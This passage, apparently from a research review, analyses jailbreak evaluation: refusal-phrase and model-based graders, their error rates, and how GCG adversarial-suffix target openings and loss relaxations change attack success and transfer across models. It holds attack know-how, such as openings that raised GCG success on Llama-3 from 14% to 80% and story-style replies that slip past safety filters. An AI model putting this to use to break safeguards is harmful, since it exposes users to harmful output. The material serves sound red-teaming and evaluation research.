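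The newer models still word their refusals differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned its role as an AI in 68% of its refusals, and no other model did so in more than 10%. The Qwen3 models often implied a refusal without stating it. Models in the same family don't always share these habits. The two sizes of Llama 3.1 refused in almost the same way, but Qwen3-32B apologised about four times as often as Qwen3-8B.

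The commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic apologised in more than 90% of their refusals in early 2024, but in 4% or fewer by early 2026. Anyone who learned to recognise refusals from the 2024 models would look for "I'm sorry".

To check that the percentages did not depend on the particular prompts, Li and colleagues repeated the collection with 262 prompts, about half of them new, on the 13 model configurations still available. The rates moved by 3.4 percentage points on average, so they seem to be stable traits of the models. However, the models did not all refuse the same requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 55% of the requests and Llama 3.1 8B refused 92%, and a model that declines only the worst requests may word its refusals to suit them. The figures also don't measure how reliably a refusal identifies its model, which Sun and colleagues tested for ordinary answers with a classifier.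 But differences this large explain why Pasquini and colleagues found a plainly harmful request so useful for fingerprinting.

### Grading with a list of phrases

The simplest grader checks each reply against a list of refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". If the reply begins with one (or, in some versions, contains one anywhere), the grader records a refusal, and otherwise it records a successful attack. Zou and colleagues scored their adversarial suffixes with such a list, and the refusal detector in JailbreakBench, a widely used set of test requests, was developed from the same list. The method takes almost no compute and always gives the same result for the same text.

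A list of refusal phrases counts any reply it doesn't match as a successful jailbreak, including refusals in unlisted words and pure nonsense. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the services running Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 blocked 9.5% of the requests and returned no text. An empty reply contains no refusal phrase, so a list without a rule for empty replies would count each of these blocks as a successful attack. The list can also count a successful attack as a refusal, when a reply opens with "I'm sorry" but then gives the harmful answer.

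Tailoring the list of refusal openings to the model helps less than one might expect. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* describes a decoding method that recognises refusals by their openings, with a separate list for each of seven models. Its developers started with the JailbreakBench list and some common openings added by hand. They then generated thousands of replies from each model, labelled them with WildGuard (a language model trained to detect refusals and harmful content) and collected the openings of refusals that the basic list had missed. They kept an opening only if at least 98% of the replies that began with it were refusals. This added two openings for Qwen2.5-7B, four for Llama-3.1-8B and 20 for one of the Gemma 4 models.

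The 98% rule ensures that a reply with a listed opening is nearly always a refusal, but the list can still miss many refusals, and how many it misses depends heavily on the model. When the models always picked their most likely next token, the lists missed 2.5% of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals and 20.3% of Qwen2.5-7B's. Nearly all the missed Qwen refusals either steered the user towards something harmless or objected to the request, without first saying that the model would not help.

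Yet Qwen2.5-7B's refusals can be as formulaic as any model's. On the openly harmful requests in JailbreakBench, 87 of its 91 refusals began "I'm sorry, but I". Most of the misses came from other prompts, so a list tested only on openly harmful requests will look more reliable than it is.

Sampling settings also change the wording, mainly temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of tokens is. At temperature T, the model raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose a stock first word has probability 0.9 at temperature 1, and ten alternatives share the remaining 0.1 equally. At temperature 2, the stock word's probability falls to 0.49. It is still the most likely way for a refusal to start, but the model now refuses in other ways more often.

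The researchers measured this effect in Qwen2.5-7B, using harmful requests that the model refused when it always picked the most likely token. They sampled ten replies to each request at each temperature, or 10,190 replies per temperature. Three model-based graders decided by majority vote which replies were refusals. The table gives percentages of all replies.

| Reply | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.5 | Temperature 2 |
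|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a listed opening | 72.5 | 61.7 | 47.3 |
| Refusal in other words | 23.1 | 32.2 | 45.2 |
| Coherent answer | 4.3 | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| Incoherent or undecided | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.2 |

The share of refusals that began with a listed opening fell from 75.8% at temperature 1 to 51.1% at temperature 2. A grader that relied on the list would have counted 27.5% of replies as non-refusals at temperature 1 and 52.7% at temperature 2, compared with the panel's 4.3% and 6.2%. The panel probably undercounts answers, though. In a check of 50 replies, most of the human annotators disagreed with five of its 25 refusal verdicts and with none of the other 25. Some of the unusually worded refusals at high temperature may therefore be answers, but much of the apparent drop in refusals is a change of wording.

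Each refusal that the list misses is counted as a success, which inflates the attack success rate (ASR). Suppose that an attack produces 100 replies, of which 80 are refusals and 20 are harmful, and that no harmful reply matches the list. The true ASR is 20%. A list that catches 75.8% of the refusals misses about 19 of them, so the measured ASR is 39%. A list that catches only 51.1% misses about 39, so the measured ASR is 59%. In the formula given earlier for the expected ASR, the grader's TPR is 1 because it catches every harmful reply, and its false positive rate is the share of refusals it misses.

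Missed refusals can also make an attack appear to transfer when it doesn't. Suppose that an attack succeeds on 40% of requests to its source model and never on the target, and that the list catches 75.8% of refusals from both models. The reported success rates would be 55% on the source and 24% on the target, giving a transfer ratio of 0.44 instead of 0.

A list that suits one target better than another can also produce a false ranking. Suppose that Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both gave harmful replies to 20% of requests and refused the rest. At the miss rates measured for their tailored lists, the reported ASR would be 22% for Llama and 36% for Qwen. A reader of the transfer table would wrongly conclude that the attack transfers better to Qwen.

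Some studies draw several replies to each request and count a success if any of them passes, which makes false successes more likely. If the list has a 24.2% chance of missing each refusal, independently of the others, it will miss at least one of eight 89% of the time. Refusals of the same request tend to resemble each other, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 24.2%.

### Grading with a language model

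Most recent studies use a language model as the grader. It reads the request and the reply and decides whether the reply is harmful, so in principle it can recognise a refusal in any words. Some graders are general chat models with written instructions, and others are smaller models trained for the task. These graders can also refuse to label a reply. When Li and colleagues tried Claude Opus 4.8 as an alternative to GPT-5.5, Anthropic's service returned no usable label for five of the 100 replies in the validation sample, apparently because the requests were about dangerous subjects. Leaving such cases out removes some of the most serious requests from the results.

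*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these graders are influenced by a reply's style as well as its content. The study used a language model to rewrite 100 replies that people had already labelled, half of them harmful, as a bulleted list, as a news report and as a story. A person who had not seen the original labels judged the new versions and agreed with those labels in at least 99% of cases, so any change in a grader's verdicts should be an effect of style.

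The four graders, all trained for safety work, were WildGuard, Google's ShieldGemma, Meta's LLaMA Guard 3, and the classifier from HarmBench, another collection of test requests. The table shows the percentage of harmful replies each grader missed in each style. It also shows the percentage of safe replies each grader wrongly flagged, both in the original style and when written as stories.

| Grader | Missed: original | Missed: bullets | Missed: news | Missed: story | Flagged: original | Flagged: story |
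|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12 | 14 | 24 | 36 | 22 | 14 |
| ShieldGemma | 50 | 48 | 52 | 70 | 10 | 4 |
| WildGuard | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 12 | 18 |

Retelling the replies as stories raised the rate of missed harm by 24 percentage points for HarmBench's grader, 20 for ShieldGemma and 10 for WildGuard. Each grader saw only 50 harmful replies, so these increases amount to 12, 10 and 5 replies. With bullet points, all four graders judged one or two more replies in 100 correctly, which could easily be chance.

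The three graders that missed more harm in stories also flagged fewer safe replies, so they had become more lenient towards everything written in that style. LLaMA Guard 3 became slightly stricter. Half the replies are harmful in every version, but based on the table, HarmBench's grader would give an attack success rate of 55% for the originals and 39% for the stories, while LLaMA Guard 3 would give 54% and 58%.

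The styles in that experiment were artificial. Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) tested graders on replies as the models had written them, in *AdvPrefix*, a paper mainly about which opening an attack should aim for. They attacked Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 with GCG, labelled 800 replies by hand and compared their labels with those of three graders: the HarmBench classifier, JailbreakBench's grader (Llama 3 70B with instructions) and StrongREJECT's (a small version of Gemma trained for grading). They counted a reply as a success only if it was complete, on topic, detailed and realistic.

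All three graders tended to overestimate the attacks' success, most of all on Gemma 2, where a true ASR of 10% was estimated at nearly 40%. The errors involved replies that opened as if to comply but gave nothing of use, never direct refusals. Some replies announced a tutorial and stopped, while others went off topic or made a joke of the request. In one example, all three graders rated a reply as harmful even though it had turned a dangerous request into advice about sowing seeds.

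Llama 2 and Gemma 2 both resisted about 90% of the attacks, but Llama 2 mostly refused outright, while Gemma 2 rarely did and nearly always gave an incomplete or useless reply instead. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the graders' developers had worked mainly with replies from older models, which tended either to refuse or to give real help. The agreement rates fit this explanation. HarmBench's grader matched the human labels on 93.5% of Llama 2's replies but on only 76.0% of Gemma 2's. StrongREJECT's was the most accurate of the three, at 94.5% and 82.5%, although the researchers had chosen its cut-off score to suit this set of replies.

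Errors like these can change which of two models looks safer, or whether they differ at all. In a related experiment, where the attacks again aimed for the usual "Sure, here is" opening, JailbreakBench's grader gave an ASR of 41.1% for Llama 2 and 38.0% for Llama 3, which makes the two models look about equally vulnerable. A grader that Zhu and colleagues designed to check for completeness and realism gave 42.1% for Llama 2 and 14.1% for Llama 3, about a third of the rate for Llama 2. The attacks in this experiment were developed on the same models they were tested on, but the same graders would distort a table of transfer results in the same way.

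Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a jailbreak. In the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) note that some studies count any reply that does not explicitly refuse, some require a serious attempt to respond, and others require the reply to achieve the harmful aim. They give this as one reason they could not always reproduce published success rates. The reply about sowing seeds is a success by the first definition and a failure by the third. A study should apply the same definition to every model, but a grader that mistakes a compliant opening for help does not apply it consistently.

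### When comparing two rates cancels the error

Maple and colleagues built their benchmark for MLCommons, a consortium that develops shared tests for AI systems. They ran 264 harmful requests on eight open-weight models, first unaltered and then transformed by known jailbreak techniques. An ensemble of language models, calibrated against human labels, gave each reply separate scores for how far it treated the harmful act as acceptable and how much practical help it gave. A reply that condemns an act can therefore still count as dangerous if it explains how to do it. These graders tended to flag safe replies as unsafe, and the researchers excluded one of their twelve attacks from the analysis because the graders could not assess it properly.

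The benchmark's main result is that the rate of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% with one, a "resilience gap" of 7.57 percentage points. The same graders and criteria apply to both conditions, so a change in the rate should reflect the attack and not the method of measurement.

This works to a definite extent. Rearranging the earlier formula, the rate that a grader reports when the true rate is α is

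FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α

If TPR and FPR are the same with and without the attack, the first term cancels when one reported rate is subtracted from the other, leaving

reported gap = (TPR − FPR) × true gap

A constant rate of false alarms therefore adds nothing to the gap, but the grader's errors still shrink it. If a grader catches 80% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 20% of safe ones, a true rise of 10 percentage points shows up as 6. The ranking of models stays correct as long as every model's gap shrinks by the same factor. False alarms do distort a ratio of two rates, because they remain in both the numerator and the denominator. This is why the imaginary attack above had a transfer ratio of 0.44 even though it never worked on its target.

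The cancellation fails if the grader's accuracy differs between models. For example, if an attack raises the true rate of harmful replies by 20 points in each of two models, and the grader's TPR − FPR is 0.8 for one model's style and 0.5 for the other's, the reported increases are 16 and 10 points. The attack seems to transfer better to the first model only because the grader classifies that model's replies more accurately.

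It also fails if the attack itself changes the style of the replies, as requests for role-play or fiction inevitably will. Suppose a model gives harmful replies half the time with or without an attack, but writes them as stories when attacked. With the error rates that Eiras and colleagues measured, HarmBench's grader would report harmful replies 55% of the time without the attack and 39% with it, wrongly suggesting that the attack made the model safer.

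Three of the eight models in the MLCommons benchmark had lower unsafe rates with the attacks than without them. Maple and colleagues list several possible explanations, including the graders' behaviour, genuine robustness, failure to understand the transformed request, and a tendency to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. Their results do not distinguish between these explanations.

A researcher who knows a grader's error rates can correct for them by solving the formula for the true rate:

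α = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Correcting for a grader's errors requires error rates measured on replies by the same model under the same attack, and someone must label those replies by hand. A few dozen labels are not enough for a precise correction. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, the graders agreed with people on 45 of 50 replies (90%), with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 96%. People also disagree with one another, and in that check pairs of annotators gave the same label to between 82% and 90% of the replies.

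### Filters trained on other models' prose

Companies also use classifiers of this kind, such as LLaMA Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard, as output filters, which check a chat model's reply and block it if it seems harmful. Developers usually train a filter on replies from whatever models are available at the time, and a company may then use it with a different model that has different response habits. If the filter has partly learned the style of its training examples, it may be less reliable on the new model's replies.

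A filter that blocks a useless joke about a dangerous request does little harm, although the same mistake badly distorts a success rate. If a filter misses a harmful reply, the reply goes straight to the user and can't be taken back. WildGuard's misses rose from one harmful reply in 50 to six in 50. That would be tolerable in some benchmarks, but in a filter it means six times as many harmful replies get through.

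It is less clear how much the ordinary differences between chat models affect a filter. Bullet points, one of the most visible differences, hardly affected any of the four graders. A news style made HarmBench's grader miss more but barely affected the others. Storytelling, which a user can ask for from any model, caused trouble for three of the four. In the MLCommons benchmark, role-play was among the most effective kinds of attack. If the benchmark's graders were also lenient towards fiction, role-play's true success rate would be higher than reported, though the MLCommons standard instructs graders to assess what a reply means, whatever its form.

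LLaMA Guard 3's results suggest that a change in style does not always make a filter miss more harm, though it flagged more safe replies when they were written as stories. A company can test its own filter on replies from the model it guards, including replies produced under attack. It would have to repeat the test when the model changes, since Ko and colleagues found that an update can alter a model's style more than a new subject does.

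## Forcing one opening phrase on models that begin differently

Response habits affect both how attacks are built and how graders score them. In the attack by Zou and colleagues, the search rates each candidate suffix by how likely it makes one fixed opening, such as "Sure, here is" followed by the request. Most later attacks of this kind used the same phrase for every model. A model that rarely begins with "Sure", even when it complies, should be harder to attack for a reason unrelated to its safety. Several experiments have tested this by changing the opening or requiring it less strictly.

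### The cost of an unusual opening

As explained earlier, the loss that the search tries to lower has two parts. If o is the target opening, x is the whole prompt including the suffix, and refusals never begin with o, then

L = −ln P(o | x) = −ln P(comply | x) − ln P(o | x, comply)

The first part can be called the safety term and the second the style term. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

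Suppose a model begins 60% of its compliant replies with "Here" and 1% with "Sure". The style term is 0.51 nats for an attack that aims for "Here" and 4.61 nats for one that aims for "Sure". This gap of 4.09 nats does not depend on how often the model complies. An attacker aiming for "Sure" would measure a loss of 4.61 nats even if the model complied with every request, while an attacker aiming for "Here" would measure that loss only if the model complied with one request in 60.

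If the style term were constant, the suffix with the lowest loss would still be the one that makes compliance most likely. But a suffix can change a model's wording as well as its decision. Raising the share of compliant replies that begin with "Sure" from 1% to 60% lowers the loss by 4.09 nats, the same as raising the chance of compliance from one in 60 to certainty. The suffix is short, often 20 tokens, and the search may use much of it to change the first word. That part of the suffix could be useless on a target model with different habits.

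If the style explanation is right, an opening that suits the source model should make that model easier to attack, and an attack that puts fewer constraints on the response's wording should transfer better.

The first token of the opening phrase matters most because it largely determines whether the model complies. After "Sure", the rest of the phrase follows almost automatically. *AmpleGCG* (2024), a paper on generating adversarial suffixes, traced a suffix search for one request on Llama-2 7B Chat. Some suffixes with a low loss failed, while many with a higher loss worked. When low-loss suffixes failed, the loss was much higher on the first token than on later ones, and the model tended to start with a word such as "Sorry".

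Averaging the loss over tokens can hide an unlikely first token. If the first token of a ten-token opening has a probability of 0.05 and each of the others 0.99, the mean loss is 0.31 nats per token, the same as if every token had a probability of 0.73. But the model starts the phrase 5% of the time in the first case and 73% of the time in the second.

The loss also does not measure what comes after the opening. The probability of a harmful answer that begins with o is P(o | x) multiplied by the probability that the model, having written o, then gives real help. A search that lowers L raises the first factor but may leave the second unchanged or reduce it.

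### Replacing "Sure, here" with "Here"

*Iterative Self-Tuning LLMs for Enhanced Jailbreaking Capabilities* (2024) measured how unlikely models are to begin with the usual opening, "Sure, here is". Given only a harmful request, Mistral, Llama-2 and Llama-3 all had a high average loss on the phrase, which the paper takes as a sign that it does not suit them. However, the loss depends both on how often a model complies and on how often it starts with that phrase when it does. A model that refuses nearly every harmful request will have a high loss on any compliant opening, including the one it uses most often.

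The style term is easier to see on harmless requests, since the model complies with almost all of them. *Iterative Self-Tuning LLMs for Enhanced Jailbreaking Capabilities* reports that Llama-3 often answers these with "I am happy to help you with that!", and that Llama-2 uses the same sentence with a space in front. Zhu and colleagues observed that Llama-3 often begins with "Here". *SDialog* found the same, though "Here" had an average probability of only 0.26. The studies agree that "Sure" is unusual for Llama-3 but differ on its usual opening, which probably depends on the prompts. Even an opening that a model uses about a quarter of the time has a style term of around 1.35 nats.

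Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of this mismatch in December 2024. They attacked Llama-3 8B with GCG, then repeated the attack with "Here is" instead of "Sure, here is" at the start of each target opening. Nothing else about the objective changed, so this is the cleanest available test of the first prediction.

The new openings consistently gave a lower final loss. Their effect on the attack success rate (ASR) is less clear, because the December 2024 version of the paper shows it only in a scatter plot, with one point per run and no numerical values. The main text says success rates were higher, but the caption says they stayed the same or improved slightly.

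The lower loss confirms that "Sure" carried a style penalty, but under the split, dropping an unlikely word from the phrase would lower the loss even if no additional reply complied. Success rates are better evidence of whether the penalty hindered the attack, and according to the caption they barely changed. The test also used the model on which the search ran, so it gives no direct evidence about transfer.

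### From 14% to 80%

The same paper, which Zhu and colleagues later presented at NeurIPS 2025, is better known for a much larger effect. Its abstract reports that new target openings raised GCG's success on Llama-3 from 14% to 80%. This comparison changed more than one word. The researchers selected an opening for each model and request based on how readily the model would begin that way and how often it then gave a complete and realistic answer. Only the first criterion concerns the style term. The 14% and 80% figures also come from a setting in which the search could alter the whole prompt, whereas the usual attack only adds a suffix to the request.

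Most of the gain comes from the selected openings rather than from letting the search write the whole prompt. With the usual opening, attacks on Llama-3 succeeded 16.4% of the time when the search wrote a 40-token suffix and 14.1% when it wrote a whole prompt of the same length. With the selected openings, the rates were 69.7% and 79.5%. It is not yet clear which of the openings' two qualities mattered.

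Zhu and colleagues divided failed attempts into outright refusals and replies that began as if to comply but were incomplete, off topic or unrealistic. An ASR is therefore the share of attempts that met no outright refusal, multiplied by the share of those that succeeded. A better match to the model's style should mainly raise the first share, while a better continuation should mainly raise the second. The table gives both as percentages, calculated from the published results. The first four rows are for 20-token suffixes, and the last is the headline comparison.

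| Model attacked | No outright refusal: usual opening | No outright refusal: selected opening | Success among these: usual | Success among these: selected | ASR: usual | ASR: selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 27.7 | 30.0 | 47 | 80 | 13.0 | 24.0 |
| Llama-3 8B | 54.4 | 76.3 | 24 | 72 | 12.8 | 54.6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 51.7 | 82.0 | 32 | 55 | 16.8 | 45.0 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 96.0 | 83.0 | 12 | 51 | 11.2 | 42.0 |
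| Llama-3 8B, whole prompt | 83.8 | 99.7 | 17 | 80 | 14.1 | 79.5 |

In the main comparison, the share of attempts that avoided an outright refusal rose by a factor of only 1.2, while the success rate among those attempts rose by a factor of 4.7. Nearly all of the gain came from what the model wrote after its opening. Gemma-2 is an even clearer case, because it refused outright more often with the selected openings, yet the attack succeeded almost four times as often. Llama-3.1 is the only model for which the two rates rose by similar factors.

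The fall in refusals on the two Llama-3 models fits the style explanation, but it could also have happened because their safety training covered the usual opening better than other openings. In that case, a new phrase would lower the safety term as well as the style term.

A further comparison bears on style alone. If a rigid phrase is the obstacle, the attack should do better when any of several openings will do. Zhu and colleagues tried this by adding up the probabilities of four selected openings inside the logarithm:

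L = −ln [P(o₁ | x) + P(o₂ | x) + P(o₃ | x) + P(o₄ | x)]

With 20-token suffixes, this raised the ASR on Llama-3.1 from 45% to 60% but changed it by at most two points either way on the other three models. The invented example suggests why. Once the attack targets "Here", which covers 60% of compliant replies, also accepting "Sure" saves less than 0.02 nats. Additional openings help only if the first one leaves much of the model's usual wording uncovered.

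The paper's remaining checks support the same conclusion. With the usual opening, suffixes with a lower loss led to fewer outright refusals but more incomplete or off-topic replies, and over 80% of attempts failed at every level of loss. When the researchers placed the opening in the model's reply themselves, which brings the loss to zero, outright refusals disappeared but success was still not much higher. The researchers used their own grader both to select openings and to score the attacks, but this does not explain the gain from selected openings. When StrongREJECT's grader scored the headline comparison, success rose from 14.5% with the usual opening to 84.2% with selected ones.

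### Splitting the loss again, for transfer

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding not Forcing*, tested the second prediction, that an attack transfers better when it demands less about wording. They divided the loss in a slightly different way. Let o be the target opening and o′ the one with which the model really begins once an attack has succeeded. The loss on o is then the loss on o′ plus a remainder:

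L(o) = L(o′) + [L(o) − L(o′)]

They call the remainder the response pattern constraint. If both openings occur only in compliant replies, the probability of complying cancels out and leaves

L(o) − L(o′) = ln P(o′ | x, comply) − ln P(o | x, comply)

which is purely a matter of style. In the example above, with "Sure" as the target and "Here" as the real opening, it is the gap of 4.09 nats.

The loss on the real opening can also be split into a part for the first few tokens, which are enough to commit the model to answering, and a part for the rest. Yang and colleagues call the second part the token tail constraint and consider it superfluous, because a jailbreak does not depend on how the rest of the opening is worded or laid out. Models format this part differently. In replies with numbered steps, Llama-3 and Gemma put a blank line before "Step 1" and set it in bold, Llama-2 uses a single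 line break and plain type, and Yi-1.5-9B uses a blank line and plain type. A search that includes these tokens in its loss favours strings that produce one particular layout.

To see how much of the loss was unnecessary, the researchers measured Llama-3's loss on the first ten tokens of its own answers to harmless requests. This loss lay between 0.04 and 0.24. The standard attack's loss on its target opening was still well above that range at the end of the search. With both constraints removed, it was mostly within the range, which means the target opening had become about as natural for the model as its everyday replies.

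They then ran four versions of the attack three times each, searching on 20 harmful requests from HarmBench and testing on 200. HarmBench's classifier graded the replies. The first table shows the ASR in per cent, with the standard deviation over the three runs, for strings developed on Llama-3 8B.

| Model attacked | Baseline | Pattern constraint removed | Tail constraint removed | Both removed |
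|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B (source) | 31.5 ± 27.6 | 51.0 ± 25.3 | 25.8 ± 19.6 | 85.2 ± 0.3 |
| Llama-2 7B | 2.2 ± 1.5 | 4.7 ± 8.1 | 6.0 ± 0.5 | 21.0 ± 7.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 4.5 ± 3.6 | 1.2 ± 1.6 | 10.7 ± 9.9 |
| Qwen2 7B | 31.5 ± 15.6 | 87.8 ± 2.1 | 24.8 ± 9.8 | 87.5 ± 1.7 |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 24.0 ± 7.0 | 54.0 ± 8.7 | 20.3 ± 11.5 | 58.8 ± 22.3 |
| Vicuna 7B | 17.8 ± 4.2 | 88.1 ± 3.1 | 10.2 ± 3.0 | 88.2 ± 1.0 |
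| GPT-3.5 | 46.8 ± 17.9 | 63.2 ± 15.7 | 35.0 ± 17.3 | 72.2 ± 7.8 |
| GPT-4 | 5.8 ± 3.3 | 10.7 ± 2.5 | 1.3 ± 0.6 | 13.5 ± 4.9 |
| Mean of the seven targets | 18.4 | 44.8 | 14.1 | 50.3 |

The second table gives the same measurements for strings developed on Llama-2 7B.

| Model attacked | Baseline | Pattern constraint removed | Tail constraint removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B (source) | 50.8 ± 14.7 | 81.7 ± 1.2 | 20.7 ± 7.6 | 77.8 ± 1.5 |
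| Llama-3 8B | 2.5 ± 0.0 | 3.3 ± 0.3 | 2.8 ± 2.1 | 5.2 ± 1.2 |
| Gemma 7B | 1.0 ± 0.9 | 15.5 ± 2.2 | 2.2 ± 2.5 | 15.8 ± 5.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 25.3 ± 7.1 | 81.7 ± 3.3 | 29.3 ± 13.5 | 81.8 ± 3.5 |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 32.3 ± 13.1 | 69.0 ± 6.1 | 24.3 ± 3.9 | 67.0 ± 3.1 |
| Vicuna 7B | 18.7 ± 4.1 | 81.2 ± 4.1 | 21.2 ± 13.8 | 82.3 ± 3.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 57.3 ± 19.7 | 78.2 ± 2.6 | 46.2 ± 15.6 | 80.2 ± 1.5 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7 ± 3.4 | 13.5 ± 0.9 | 4.2 ± 2.1 | 16.7 ± 2.8 |
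| Mean of the seven targets | 20.5 | 49.3 | 18.6 | 49.9 |

Removing the pattern constraint more than doubled mean transfer from both source models. Removing only the tail constraint made no clear difference, since the small drops in the means were well within the variation between runs. On Qwen2 and Vicuna, the improvement from removing the pattern constraint was large enough to establish with three runs. On GPT-3.5, with Llama-3 as the source, the baseline and the improved version were about one standard deviation apart.

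Removing the tail constraint mattered only when the pattern constraint was already gone, and mainly for strings from Llama-3. For those strings, it raised success on Llama-2 from 4.7% to 21.0% and made results on Llama-3 itself far more consistent. It changed almost nothing for strings from Llama-2. Yang and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 already tends to use the layout in their target opening, while Llama-3 tends to use another. This fits the style explanation, but two source models are too few to confirm it.

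The improvement also carried over to other requests. Strings from Llama-3 had been developed on the 20 HarmBench requests. Their average success on the seven targets rose from 38% to 72% on 320 requests from AIR-Bench 2024, and from 8% to 46% on 217 requests collected from real jailbreak attempts.

### Was it the style?

These results look like strong support for the view that stylistic demands block transfer. Three features of the experiment make that conclusion less secure.

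The baseline was already adapted to each source model. It targeted "Here is" on Llama-3 and "Sure, here" on Llama-2, yet the strings from Llama-3 succeeded on only 18.4% of requests on average. An opening that suits the source model was therefore not enough for good transfer. A defender of the style explanation could argue that the right first word only partly matches the model's style, because the baseline's loss remained above the model's normal range. *Iterative Self-Tuning LLMs for Enhanced Jailbreaking Capabilities* also found that Llama-2 was unlikely to begin with "Sure, here is", so its usual opening is in dispute.

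More seriously, removing the pattern constraint changed the input as well as the loss. The target models received different text in the two conditions, and different text can make a model more willing to comply regardless of how it usually words its responses. The change may have lowered the safety term, the style term or both, and the experiment cannot separate them. Giving the models the changed input without any optimised string could help separate them, but the published tables don't include this test.

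A jailbreak can also transfer without making the model begin with the target phrase. In the examples that Yang and colleagues print, baseline strings made Llama-2 and Qwen2 comply with a harmful request, but neither reply began with that phrase. Llama-2 began with a title instead. Some attempts failed for reasons unrelated to style or refusal, since GPT-4 and Vicuna replied that they could not make sense of the garbled text.

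Success still depended mainly on the target's own resistance. With both constraints removed, strings from Llama-3 succeeded on 88% of requests to Vicuna but on only 21% to Llama-2 and 13.5% to GPT-4. Strings from Llama-2 hardly ever worked on Llama-3. Relaxing the wording helped less against these models than it should have if rigid wording were the main barrier.

### The same method measured again

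*Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) helps to narrow down where the gain came from. Its baselines include both standard GCG and the method without the two constraints. Like the earlier study, it used 20 HarmBench requests for the search, 200 for testing, and HarmBench's classifier. The important difference is that it appears to have given every method the changed input.

With Llama-2 as the source, mean transfer to seven targets was 52.5% for standard GCG and 59.1% for the method without the constraints. With Yi-1.5-9B as the source, the rates were 43.1% and 46.2%, but that three-point difference means little because the table's caption marks its standard deviations as placeholders. The advantage was 29 points in 2025 and at most seven points in these results.

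Five of the targets appear in both studies: Qwen2, Yi, Vicuna, Gemma 7B and GPT-3.5. On these, with Llama-2 as the source, Yang and colleagues found an average of 27% for standard GCG and 65% with both constraints removed. Xiao and colleagues found averages of 49% and 60%. The gap is smaller in their study mostly because standard GCG did better. On Vicuna, its result rose from 18.7% to 73.8%, although the 2026 strings were only a fifth as long.

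The changed input is the most likely reason. It seems to account for most of the improvement that the earlier study reported, with the change in the loss adding a little more. It is unclear whether the input helps by aligning the model's wording with the target opening, as Yang and colleagues argue, or simply by making the model more likely to comply. GPT-3.5 is an exception, since standard GCG did worse on it in 2026 than in 2025.

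Xiao and colleagues mainly studied a different way of choosing among candidate suffixes during the search, which left the target openings unchanged. It raised standard GCG's mean transfer from 52.5% to 69.7% with Llama-2 as the source, and from 43.1% to 63.4% with Yi. In the same tables, removing the constraints produced much smaller gains. With the improved search, the method without the constraints reached 71.6% from Llama-2, slightly above standard GCG with the same search, and 60.0% from Yi, below it.

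Poor transfer may therefore be due as much to an incomplete search as to the forced opening. The two explanations overlap, because a rigid opening makes the search harder, and a better search can meet a stylistic requirement that a weaker search cannot. But strings that met the requirement more fully transferred better, when they should have transferred worse if the requirement itself harmed transfer.

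### A common opening that transferred best

A May 2026 survey by Xu and colleagues poses a more direct challenge. They developed 13 kinds of jailbreak on four source models (DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama-3 8B) and tested them on Gemma-3 27B, Qwen3 8B and Llama-3.2 3B. LLM-Adaptive, which steers models towards a fixed first word such as "Sure", transferred best, with an average attack success rate of 43%. PAP, which uses persuasion, came second at 35.8%, and ReNeLLM, which disguises a request as another task, came third at 32.3%.

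Xu and colleagues suggest that an attack demanding the same opening from every model transfers because language models share a tendency to continue in the direction set by their first words. They attribute such transferable weaknesses to "common generative priors rather than model-specific flaws". This conflicts with the view that differences in openings are a major obstacle to transfer, which would make such an attack among the least transferable.

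The split is consistent with this result because the style term depends on the prompt. A model that rarely uses "Sure" in ordinary conversation may readily use it when the context makes it natural, so its everyday habits reveal little about how hard it is to elicit the word under attack. The mismatch of openings can explain failed transfer only if it persists after the attack has changed the context, and the target's first words in response to ordinary prompts cannot establish that.

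The result does not prove that the shared opening causes the transfer, though. LLM-Adaptive combines automated search with human-written text, and that text may transfer well regardless of the opening. The survey did not test a version that aimed for another opening. It also did not publish transfer results for each pair of source and target models, so the average could hide a strong dependence on how similar the two models are. LLM-Adaptive also lost more than half its effectiveness when transferred, whereas PAP had a transfer ratio of 0.90.

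When Xu and colleagues ran LLM-Adaptive directly on ten models, it succeeded on 91% to 99% of requests with six of them and on 5% or fewer with the other four, Qwen2.5-Max, o1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Qwen2.5-Max was not robust in general, since a multi-turn attack succeeded on 73% of requests. The smaller Qwen2.5 7B was among the six vulnerable models, at 96%. A preference for other first words is unlikely to produce such a sharp division by itself. Safety training or filtering aimed at this kind of attack seems a more likely cause, and the survey attributes the improvement to newer training methods.

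### When compliance has no typical opening

The target-opening objective assumes that a model's decision shows in its first few words. In *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (October 2026), Ho, Islam and colleagues examined a task in which this assumption fails, using factual questions rather than harmful requests. They gave a model a passage with a false claim, such as that the BBC develops macOS, and asked who develops macOS. Llama-3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma-2 9B often rejected the passage and answered from memory. The researchers used GCG to find a short string that, when added to the passage, made the model answer from it.

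This resembles a jailbreak because the model resists at first, sometimes opening with something like "I'm afraid that's a mistake". Ho and colleagues therefore looked for an equivalent of "Sure, here is" that would signal acceptance of the passage whatever the question. They took cases where a plainly worded instruction had made the model follow the passage, and compared the token probabilities with and without that instruction.

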